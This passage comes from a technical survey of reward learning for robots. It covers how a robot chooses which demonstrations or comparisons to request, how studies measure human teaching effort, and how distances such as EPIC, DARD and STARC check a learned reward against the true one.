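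Computing the posterior took about five seconds to five minutes per request, while scoring the situations took almost no time. At five minutes each, 50 requests for a single action would keep a person waiting for over four hours. Speed matters more here than in ordinary IRL, where the computer can do all its work after the person has finished demonstrating. The team also tried a faster variational method, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing requests.

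### How much choosing saves

Trinh and colleagues tested requests in their simulated grid world and driving game. A robot that chose states by the value-at-risk rule and stopped at demonstration sufficiency needed 12.95% fewer demonstrated states than one that received demonstrations from random states. With the alternative stopping rule, which requires a set improvement over an existing policy, the reduction was 13.24%. The robot that chose its states judged when to stop no less accurately.

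In the same paper, the 11 people who chose their own demonstrations needed over 60% fewer than the simulated teachers, who chose at random. If random choice takes 100 demonstrations, these figures suggest about 87 when the robot requests them and fewer than 40 when a person chooses them. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline, and a method that beats it slightly may do worse than letting the teacher choose.

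But the two savings come from different experiments, and the researchers did not test the robot's requests on people. A fair comparison would give one group of people the robot's requests and let another group choose examples freely. People know what they want and can pick examples that show it, while the robot can calculate which mistakes it could still make. Combining the two approaches might therefore work better than either alone.

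The saving can also be much larger than 13%. In a world with a barrier, sparse rewards and few informative places, Brown and colleagues found that random requests needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as their value-at-risk rule to bring the worst loss close to zero. If only one starting situation in 20 is informative, random choice takes 20 requests on average to reach it. The rule had only a modest advantage over random choice when people judged the robot's behaviour in dense grid worlds with 48 features, where nearly every state is informative.

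In the truck example, the benefit of choosing depends on what the robot would otherwise be shown. Another encounter like the original one, with a choice of staying, passing wide or passing close, has an expected information gain of 0.37 bits. Asking for the busier road raises this to 0.47 bits, only a quarter more. But if most encounters are on clear roads, which give 0.04 bits, asking provides about 11 times as much information as waiting for the next truck.

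Choosing what to be shown also helps only if the robot can generalise from one state to another. Melo and Lopes point out that if every possible policy is a candidate, knowing the right action in one state gives no information about the right action elsewhere. The robot then has to ask about every state, and the order hardly matters. In a simulated driving task with 16,875 states and 500 candidate rewards, their method found the right reward after around ten requests. That is impressively few for so many states, but much of the reason is that the method only had to choose from a short list that always included the true reward.

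The robot's requests can also hide mistakes in its model. Suppose one of the two lanes that the robot treats as identical has a rough surface, which is missing from its features, and the driver always takes the other. An indifferent driver would take the smooth lane ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so ten such recordings would be a clear sign that something was missing. But the robot scores the situation at zero, so it never asks about it. Adding a few demonstrations that the person chooses, or that the robot picks at random, protects against this with little extra effort.

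### Single actions or whole drives

The robot can ask for one action in one state, or for a whole trajectory from that state onwards. A trajectory gives at least as much information as its first action, and usually more. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested in a separate set of simulations whether a whole trajectory is worth the extra effort.

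Per request, whole trajectories were clearly better than single actions. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 actions, and asking for that many single actions separately gave more information than one trajectory. With separate requests, the robot can choose a new state after every answer, while much of a trajectory passes through states where it has little left to learn. In the grid with mud, water and lava, a single action was often nearly as good as a whole trajectory, because almost all the information was concentrated in a few states.

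The longer a person needs to understand each new situation, the more human time the robot saves by requesting a whole trajectory instead of separate actions. If understanding a situation takes ten seconds and each action takes one, a trajectory of nine actions takes 19 seconds, while nine separate requests take 99. The separate requests would have to provide more than five times as much information to justify the extra time. In driving, the controls change many times a second, so a short drive is more practical to request. Single actions suit slower decisions, such as where to put an object.

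### Choosing the environment

Some ambiguities remain wherever the demonstration starts. On the road where staying farther from the truck always meant driving closer to the central barrier, no demonstration could separate the weights on these two distances. The robot needed to see the driver on a different road. In *environment design*, the robot chooses both where the demonstration starts and how the world works during it.

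Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis showed in 2024 that adapting the environment in this way gives more transferable rewards than picking environments at random, but they had no guarantees. Villin and colleagues provide one for a robot that chooses from a fixed set of environments. After a warm-up in which it cycles through them all, it scores each environment $P$ by

$$g(P)=\Big\lVert\,\mathcal{H}^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}^{-1/2}\Big\rVert$$

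The matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ measures how much the expert's behaviour in $P$ would change if the reward weights changed slightly, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far. The score is high when a demonstration in $P$ would reveal something that the earlier ones did not. After the warm-up, the robot's regret in $P$ is at most this score times a factor that is the same for every environment, so the environment where a demonstration would reveal the most also has the largest bound on regret.

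Suppose a simulator has nine narrow roads, all like the one with the barrier, and one wide road where the two features vary separately. Each demonstration is one choice between two ways of passing. After one demonstration on each road, every narrow road scores 1/9 and the wide road scores 1, so the robot requests the wide road for the next eight demonstrations. After 18 demonstrations, it has nine of each kind. A robot that kept cycling through the roads would need 90 demonstrations to see the wide road nine times.

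Villin and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method at best needed only a fifth as many demonstrations as other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Actively choosing environments should matter most when many of them are near-duplicates, because cycling through them already works well when they all differ strongly. The regret bound shrinks at the same rate however many environments are available.

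This kind of request makes sense when changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration. Researchers can make the road wet in a driving simulator, but on a public road they have to wait for rain. In a laboratory, they can put a heavier object in front of a robot arm.

### Rare situations and awkward questions

Letting the robot request demonstrations is especially useful for driving because dangerous situations are rare. If a driver overtakes six times an hour and meets a tight gap once in 50 overtakes, recording one such gap takes more than eight hours of driving on average. A simulator can start the next demonstration at a tight gap.

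Brown and colleagues tested this in a simple three-lane driving simulator, where the robot's car moved twice as fast as the two others. They demonstrated safe driving with a keyboard, and the robot then asked about the states where its policy was most at risk. As the number of initial demonstrations grew, its requests moved towards rarer states and corner cases that the earlier driving had not covered. This supports the idea that a robot can find gaps in its own training. But the researchers were the only drivers, and they reported examples of the requests without measuring whether the answers improved the robot's driving.

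A situation that is informative for the robot may be strange for the person. A careful driver would never get within a metre of a truck at full speed. If a simulation starts her there, she may brake in surprise, and a learner that assumes the usual level of reliability would treat the braking as evidence about her preferences. Letting the simulation run for a few seconds before she takes over would give her time to understand the scene.

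The robot can also ask for a *critique* instead of a demonstration. Brown and colleagues tested requests in which the robot shows its own trajectory from a risky state and the person marks the good and bad parts. They argue that this can be more natural than naming an action out of context, and it only requires the person to recognise good behaviour. Their rule chose each trajectory in a hundredth of a second. An older method based on information gain learned more from each critique but took over 14 minutes to choose one, which is too long for a person to wait. These tests used simulated grids, so they do not show which kind of request people prefer.

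When a physical robot chooses what it is shown, someone has to rearrange the objects before each demonstration. In a table-setting task, Brown and colleagues had a robot learn where to put a vase or a spoon. For each request, it considered 50 random arrangements of the objects and picked the one where its placement risked being farthest from the person's choice. Averaged over 100 trials, these requests led to smaller placement errors than random arrangements did. A computer generated the demonstrations so that the researchers did not have to move the objects by hand for every request. They used the real arm only to check the learned weights afterwards.

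## How is human effort measured, and when is a comparison cheaper than a demonstration?

Comparisons usually take less human effort than demonstrations once the robot has a rough idea of what the person wants. Before that, a single demonstration can replace ten or more comparisons. In a *preference query*, the robot shows two or more behaviours and the person picks the best one, without having to control the robot. But each answer provides little information, and the person may have to wait for the next question. Whether comparisons save effort therefore depends partly on what a study counts as effort.

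### What the usual measures leave out

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | Recordings the learner uses | Their length, failed attempts, practice, putting objects back |
| Share of states shown, as in the stopping-rule study by Trinh and colleagues | How much of a small world the person covered | The time needed to understand each state |
| Minutes of teaching | Time from start to finish | How tiring the work was, and how much of the time was waiting |
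| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | How long it lasted |
| Weighted cost | A price for each type of input | Whether people would agree with the prices |

Counts of demonstrations can be misleading even within one experiment. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) gave several methods 20 inputs each from a simulated person. One baseline method also needed ten extra demonstrations for every feature missing from its list, which the 20 did not include. Counts also commonly omit practice demonstrations. In a study by Merker and colleagues, participants gave three practice demonstrations for every six that counted.

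In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and many studies report the plain average. None of the scales measures how long the task took, so a five-minute lesson and an hour-long one can get the same score.

These measures don't show whether the effort helped the robot learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it look as if it was adapting. People wasted effort exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing to help it.

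### What one answer can teach

To learn from a comparison, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann formula applied to two trajectories:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

The robot updates its posterior over rewards after every answer or demonstration. An answer to a two-way question contains at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, while a demonstration records an action at every step.

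Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, also studies richer questions, including ones where a person picks the best of several trajectories, ranks them, or says how much better one is. Picking the best of four gives at most 2 bits of information and ranking all four gives at most 4.6, but the person has to watch four trajectories instead of two.

A well-chosen comparison can still be more useful than a short demonstration. In the truck problem, after one wide pass, the cautious, moderate and hurried candidates have probabilities of 28%, 45% and 27%, and another encounter of the same kind would provide 0.37 bits of information on average. If the robot instead asks whether the driver would rather stay behind the truck or pass close to it, the probability of preferring the close pass is 2%, 73% and 95% under the three candidates, so the expected information gain is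 0.49 bits. The driver also doesn't have to pass close to a truck to answer. The comparison is more informative here because the demonstration contains only one decision, whereas two minutes of real driving contain many.

The robot can also choose its questions badly. An older rule, volume removal, selects questions for which every answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under this rule, although the answer would be worthless. The same flaw made the action-entropy rule request demonstrations in identical lanes. Expected information gain avoids this flaw and favours questions whose answer is clear to the person. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real arm, participants rated these questions significantly easier than those from volume removal.

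Another way to make questions easier is to let people answer "about equal". The model then needs a parameter for the smallest difference a person can notice. Bıyık and colleagues set it to 1, so in the model, a person comparing two equally good trajectories answers "about equal" 46% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. In simulation, the extra option reduced the number of wrong answers.

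### One demonstration first, then comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues combine the two kinds of input in a method called DemPref:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot computes a posterior over the reward weights.
2. The robot finds the question with the highest expected information gain, minus a cost for asking it.
3. If the result is negative, the robot stops. Otherwise it asks the question, updates the posterior and returns to step 2.

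The demonstrations come first because the robot can ask better questions after seeing them, while a demonstration that the person chooses freely carries the same information whenever it arrives. The stopping rule is harder to apply because the person's effort has to be expressed in bits, so somebody must decide how much information justifies a minute of the person's time. With a threshold of 0.1 bits per question, the robot would ask about staying or passing close, but it would skip a question that brings only 0.04 bits.

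In simulation, the robot needed far fewer comparisons to learn the reward weights equally well when it also had one demonstration. The table shows how many it needed with and without the demonstration.

| Simulated task | With one demonstration | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations did not always help. With three demonstrations instead of one, the robot learned faster in the lander task, faster at first in the driving task, and more slowly in the arm task. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the lower quality of the arm demonstrations, which concentrated the posterior in the wrong region.

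In a user study of DemPref, 15 people taught a real Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person used both a Bayesian IRL system, which learned from five demonstrations given by steering the arm with a keyboard, and DemPref, which learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather use that system again, and both differences were statistically significant. With the five demonstrations alone, the robot often learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block and did not try to reach the goal when the block was closer.

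Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier (p = 0.297). Many had struggled with the keyboard, but several complained about waiting for the questions, which took the computer about 45 seconds each to generate. The questions also came from the volume-removal rule, and one participant found it hard to tell what they were about.

Bıyık and colleagues chose the two amounts of teaching because a simulated user did about equally well with either, so 15 comparisons roughly replaced four demonstrations, or nearly four comparisons per demonstration. Generating 15 questions at 45 seconds each takes over 11 minutes. Even if people answered instantly, the comparisons would save time only if each of the four demonstrations took nearly three minutes or more. A faster computer or a ready-made set of trajectories would greatly lower that threshold.

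### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

DemPref starts from what the demonstrations suggest, including their mistakes. A person who carries a mug across a table may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to someone sitting nearby. The robot may infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and then have to use its early questions to correct that error. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to find such gaps before the robot asks its first question.

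The robot diagnoses the demonstrations in three steps, most of which come from the team's earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask*:

1. A language model judges, ten times for each feature, whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. The robot treats a feature as irrelevant if most of the answers are no.
2. For each remaining feature, the robot calculates the variance across the demonstrations. If the mug passes the laptop at 19, 20, 20 and 21 cm, the person was probably controlling that distance. If it passes the neighbour at 10, 25, 40 and 60 cm, they probably were not.
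3. The robot compares these variances with those of simulated demonstrators who either tried to control the feature or ignored it. It then picks the most probable set of poorly taught features.

The comparison in step 3 is needed because features have different scales, so a variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another. The language model is needed because variance alone isn't enough to tell whether a person doesn't care about a feature or couldn't attend to everything.

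The robot then adjusts its starting estimate of the weights. The table shows this for some made-up numbers, where ± gives the standard deviation.

| Feature | Estimate from demonstrations | Diagnosis | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.6 ± 0.1 | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from person | −0.1 ± 0.1 | Poorly taught | All values equally likely |
| Distance from apple | 0.2 ± 0.1 | Irrelevant, by 8 votes in 10 | 0 ± 0.11 |

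The estimate for the apple is a little less certain than the one for the laptop because two of the ten votes disagreed. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the distance from the person, so the usual information-gain rule, without modification, picks pairs of trajectories that differ in that distance.

The robot can also add an explanation, naming the poorly taught feature and asking the person to focus on it when comparing the two trajectories. It then assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone.

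Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with 20 combinations of neglected features, each starting from ten demonstrations. Without explanations, the adjusted estimate led on average to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them. This was the best of many results, so the averages are a better guide to what a user would gain.

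When the simulated demonstrations neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. If people answer as though only one feature exists, the robot doesn't learn how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, but did not test this.

### Less lifting, but not always less work

Twelve people then answered on-screen questions about the mug task, with ten comparisons for each of two neglected features. The adjusted estimate and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both worked best. The starting demonstrations were simulated, and the researchers told the robot which feature those demonstrations had neglected, so the study did not test the diagnosis.

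The explanation also lowered the average NASA-TLX workload score from about 25 to 17, and people found the questions easier to answer. But they did not rank the versions with explanations significantly higher. Some liked having one thing to focus on, while others wanted to balance the objectives themselves.

Merker and colleagues compared this with demonstrating using ratings from their earlier study, in which 12 other people moved a robot arm by hand after a similar explanation.

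| NASA-TLX score | Comparisons with explanation | Hand-guided demonstrations with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| All six scales | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| The other five scales | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant, and it accounts for about two thirds of the difference in overall workload. Comparisons without an explanation scored about 25, roughly the same as the hand-guided demonstrations. Comparing trajectories removes the lifting, but it may be just as much work overall if people don't know what to look for.

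This is weaker evidence than a test in which the same people try both methods. The groups may have used the scales differently, and one group made 20 comparisons while the other gave six demonstrations plus three for practice. The ratings also do not show which method was quicker. The demonstrations took about 17 seconds each, so comparing two eight-second clips would save almost no time.

The comparisons took place in simulation because running every trajectory the robot proposed for comparison on a real arm could be dangerous. In a separate test, the team learned rewards in a simulated kitchen and ran the best trajectories on a real arm holding a knife. With the standard method, the knife passed closer to the stove or to a box representing a cat, whichever the demonstrations had neglected, but with the adjusted estimate it stayed clear of both.

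### Helping people give better demonstrations

In the earlier study, Merker and colleagues used the same diagnosis to ask for more demonstrations. The 12 participants guided a real arm carrying a mug, and all knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay low, avoid the laptop, and avoid people. Each participant tried three conditions. Before giving three more demonstrations of each task, they received no guidance, watched the robot's own attempt, or were told which feature the robot's estimate was uncertain about.

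On a scale where the best and worst available trajectories differ by 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with the explanation, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt. These differences are small but statistically significant.

Most of the gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it gave the named feature more weight in the new recordings, on the assumption that people had paid attention to that feature. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as the unguided ones did. When the team applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant.

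The explanation led people to let the other features vary more when they taught, and most said they had emphasised the right feature. After watching the robot's attempt, people often misidentified the problem. But five people still preferred watching the attempt, the same number as preferred the explanation, partly because it gave them a specific path to fix.

The explanation did not significantly reduce time or effort in the study. Demonstrations took 16.6 seconds with the explanation and 17.3 without guidance, and workload was 25.6 compared with 28.1. Everyone gave the same number of demonstrations, so the study could not test whether guidance reduces that number. In the team's simulations, a robot that asked about the right features usually needed fewer extra demonstrations than one that asked about random features. Nobody has yet shown this reduction with people who can stop when they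 are satisfied.

### Correcting part of a movement

A person can also push or twist the arm while it is moving. This *correction* changes only part of the trajectory, so it takes less work than a full demonstration. Mehta and Losey's method learns from corrections, demonstrations and comparisons together. It trains a neural network to score the person's input higher than slightly altered versions of the same movement, and it does not need a list of features.

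Fifteen people each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, using this method and three others with six inputs per method. They gave the new method two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Behaviour cloning and AIRL, the adversarial method that recovers a reward, each received six demonstrations, and the fourth method received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

The combined method had significantly lower regret than AIRL and the method with comparisons on two tasks, and lower regret than those two and cloning on the third. Participants also thought it learned better, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach. The combined method took about ten minutes, the same as cloning. AIRL and the method with comparisons took more than 15 minutes because people had to wait while the robot trained its policy.

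Participants could have used corrections with cloning and AIRL too, but after two demonstrations the robot's behaviour was so far from what they wanted that they demonstrated the whole task again. A correction, like a comparison, is most useful when the robot's behaviour is already nearly right.

### Letting the robot choose the type of input

DemPref always asks for demonstrations first. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, instead let the robot choose before every question between a demonstration, a correction, a comparison and a yes-or-no judgement of one trajectory. It calculates the expected information gain of each and picks the highest value of

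$$\frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\log(\text{cost})}$$

A demonstration counted as 20 units of effort, a correction as 15, a comparison as 10 and a yes-or-no judgement as 5. When the robot ignored effort, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. This supports DemPref's order, although the robot sometimes went back to demonstrations in the lunar-lander task. When the robot took effort into account, it asked more yes-or-no questions.

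Taking the logarithm understates the cost of high-cost inputs. A demonstration has twice the cost of a comparison, but it needs only 1.3 times as much information to be chosen. The choice also depends on the unit of cost. If a designer wrote the same costs as 200 and 100, a demonstration would need only 1.15 times as much information. Dividing the information by the cost itself would avoid both problems.

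Fitzgerald and colleagues found that their method learned better on average than methods limited to one type of input or to a fixed order. The advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration would largely repeat the first. But the teacher was a program that always gave the best answer it could find, and the effort values were only examples, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much effort the method would save a person.

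### When a demonstration costs more than doing the job

If demonstrating a task takes enough effort, the person may be better off doing it themselves. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes this option in a planner called COIL. For each object that needs sorting, the robot can move it, ask the person to move it, ask for a demonstration of how to move it, or ask where it should go. COIL looks for the plan with the lowest total cost for all the objects. The problem resembles deciding where to build warehouses, because a demonstration takes a lot of effort at first but can then serve many similar objects.

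Vats and colleagues set the cost at 10 when the robot moves an object, 80 when the person does, and 20 for a preference request. They varied the cost of a demonstration from 50 for an experienced teacher to 200 for a novice. The table shows the average plan for 15 objects in a simulated grid.

| Cost of a demonstration | Demonstrations | Preference requests | Objects the person moves | Objects the robot moves | Total cost |
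|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 631 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 12.2 | 840 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 1.8 | 1,158 |

The change between 100 and 200 is easy to explain. If a type of object appears $n$ times and a demonstration costs $c$, teaching the robot costs $c+20+10n$ in total, while moving the objects by hand costs $80n$. Teaching is therefore cheaper when

$$n > \frac{c+20}{70}$$

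If a demonstration costs 50, teaching breaks even with a single object. At 100 it is worthwhile from the second object of the same type, and at 200 only from the fourth. Each list had 15 objects of about seven types, so few types appeared four times. Moving everything by hand would cost 1,200. COIL saves 47% of that when demonstrations cost 50, 30% at 100 and less than 4% at 200.

A preference request counts as only 20 units of effort, but it cannot replace a demonstration here, because demonstrations teach the robot how to pick up and carry an object, while in a request the person chooses from all the possible places to put it. COIL makes requests only for objects the robot will move. The closest rival method asked about all of the roughly seven object types, then left some of those objects for the person to move.

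The plan depends on the values that the researchers chose for human effort, and COIL needs the list of objects in advance. It also has to estimate the chance that the robot will learn from a demonstration. It updates this estimate after each lesson, so it stops using lessons on objects that the robot can't learn to handle.

A test of COIL with a real arm and a conveyor belt assigned a cost of 100 to each demonstration and 50 to each object the person moved. In four runs of 20 objects, COIL's average cost was 870, compared with 1,000 for sorting everything by hand. In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn how to pick up a white mug, perhaps because the shiny surface interfered with its camera. COIL gave the remaining work to the person, and the total cost was 1,280.

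## How can a learned reward be checked?

The most direct check is to compare a learned reward with the true one. But researchers know the true reward only when they wrote it themselves, as in a simulation with artificial demonstrators. With a real driver, they must compare the behaviour the learned reward produces with the driver's own, or ask the driver's opinion. These indirect checks can miss serious errors, because a wrong reward often produces the right behaviour in familiar situations.

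| What researchers have | Checks they can use | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Expected value difference, distances between rewards | Errors in situations outside the test |
| Recorded behaviour | Held-out likelihood, feature differences, trajectory error | A wrong reward that predicts the same behaviour |
| People to ask | Ratings, rankings, blind comparisons | Situations that nobody shows them |

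### What an error in the reward costs

*Expected value difference* measures how much the robot loses by planning with the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$:

$$\text{EVD} = V_R^{\pi^*_R} - V_R^{\pi^*_{\hat R}}$$

Here $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ is the best policy for the learned reward. The difference is the robot's regret, and Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule estimates a normalised version of it.

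Suppose the driver behind the truck has true weights of (3, −2) on time saved and closeness. Staying then scores 0, passing wide scores 1, and passing close scores 0. The table shows four rewards a robot might learn.

| Learned weights | Distance from (3, −2) | Learned scores: stay, wide, close | Robot's choice | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, −20) | 32.4 | 0, 10, 0 | Wide | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 1.4 | 0, 1, −1 | Wide | 0 |
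| (3, −1.4) | 0.6 | 0, 1.6, 1.8 | Close | 1 |
| (−3, 2) | 7.2 | 0, −1, 0 | Stay or close | 1 |

The plain distance between two sets of weights is a poor check. The weights farthest from the true ones lead to the right choice, while the nearest make the car pass too close. The weights in the last row reverse the driver's preferences, yet they are much nearer to the true weights than those in the first row. Dividing (3, −2) and (−3, 2) by 100 would leave them about 0.07 apart, and they would still produce opposite behaviour.

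Expected value difference avoids this problem, but it requires training a policy. The usual procedure is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call the *rollout method* in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. This method can reject a good reward because the training went badly, and it can also accept a bad reward. For example, suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned the order A, C, B. The robot still goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed. If something later blocks the way to A, the robot goes to C, the person's least preferred place.

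### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between rewards called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It removes two differences that never affect the best policy, potential-based shaping and positive scaling, and then compares what is left:

1. Choose a sample of transitions, each made up of a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$.
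2. Convert both rewards to a standard form without shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over the sample.
4. Report the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

In step 2, $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state $s$ by 5, it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by 5, so subtracting that average cancels the change. Multiplying a reward by ten does not change the correlation in step 3, so differences in scale do not affect the result.

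A small EPIC distance limits regret. The loss from using the best policy for $\hat R$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true rewards, and $K$ grows when the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound also holds in environments with different dynamics, as long as the sample covers the transitions that matter there. But it is loose. With uniform sampling in a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, $K$ can be as high as 40,000.

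The choice of sample can also hide an error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a task in which a simulated point moves around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert and 0.017 on random movements. On a mixture of the two, which covered more of the maze, the distance was 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. Human demonstrations resemble the expert sample, so they are poorly suited to revealing this kind of error.

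### Movements that cannot happen

EPIC pairs states at random when it removes shaping, so some of its transitions are physically impossible, such as a home robot jumping from one side of a room to the other. A learned reward is never trained on such transitions, so its output for them may be close to random.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). DARD follows EPIC's procedure except in step 2, where it uses a model of the environment to predict where each action would lead from $s$ and from $s'$, rather than drawing next states at random. Most of the transitions it scores are therefore possible, and the rest are close to possible.

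In a simulated task with bouncing balls to avoid, the team trained a reward on correct labels, and a policy trained on that reward did well. EPIC still gave a distance of 0.69 between this reward and the true one, while DARD gave 0.03. On a simulated robot arm, the team compared a reward trained on correct labels with one learned from preferences. Policies trained on the first earned 82, and those trained on the second earned 33. EPIC wrongly ranked the preference-based reward as closer to the true reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 differed little given the large difference in performance.

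DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment, so it lacks EPIC's protection against changed conditions. It also works badly when neighbouring transitions earn nearly the same reward, as they do for a robot that moves in tiny steps towards a goal. Small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret.

### Bounds in both directions

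Both distances can still be above zero for two rewards that are equivalent in a given environment, because they do not correct for reward shifted between an action's possible outcomes. For example, if pulling out on a dry road causes a skid one time in ten, adding 9 for a skid and subtracting 1 for a smooth exit leaves the action's average reward the same, so no decision there changes.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove it along with shaping and scale. Their Standardised Reward Comparison works as follows:

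1. Pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and compute its value $V^\pi$ under each reward.
2. Convert each reward to

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is drawn from the states that action $a$ can actually lead to.
3. Divide each converted reward by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
4. Measure the distance between the results.

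The averaging in step 2 removes differences like the one between skids and smooth exits, and the two value terms cancel any shaping. In the truck problem, a random driver averages 0.33 under the true weights, so the converted scores are −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33. The four learned rewards in the table are then at distances of 0, 0.52, 1.09 and 2 from the true reward. The distance for (4, −3) is not zero, even though the car makes the right choice, because staying scores higher than the close pass under these weights, while the driver values the two equally.

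The STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Its upper bound on regret covers any change of policy, from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, that the learned reward counts as no worse:

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \ \le\ U\,\big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R)$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $U$ is a constant. The bracket expresses the loss relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound instead uses the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the STARC distance is large, some change of policy that doesn't reduce the return under the learned reward must greatly reduce it under the true one. EPIC has no such lower bound, and neither does DARD in general.

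The team compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. In a larger task with continuous movement, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have scored zero, and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but the 0.90 would have been badly misleading on its own.

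STARC's guarantee applies only to the environment whose dynamics were used in the calculation. The reward that favors skids is at distance zero from the true reward on the dry road, so an engineer has to repeat the calculation with wet-road dynamics to check it on wet roads.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes shaping and scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes reward moved between an action's outcomes | No | No | Yes |
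| Bound on regret | Upper, for optimal policies | None proved | Upper and lower, for all policies |
| Covers changed dynamics | Yes, if the sample does | No | Only if recalculated |

### Comparing rankings of trajectories

All three distances need a true reward to compare with. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace it with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how far the reward's ranking agrees:

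$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. If the driver ranks the three options by the true weights, the four learned rewards in the truck table score 1, 0.82, 0 and −1.

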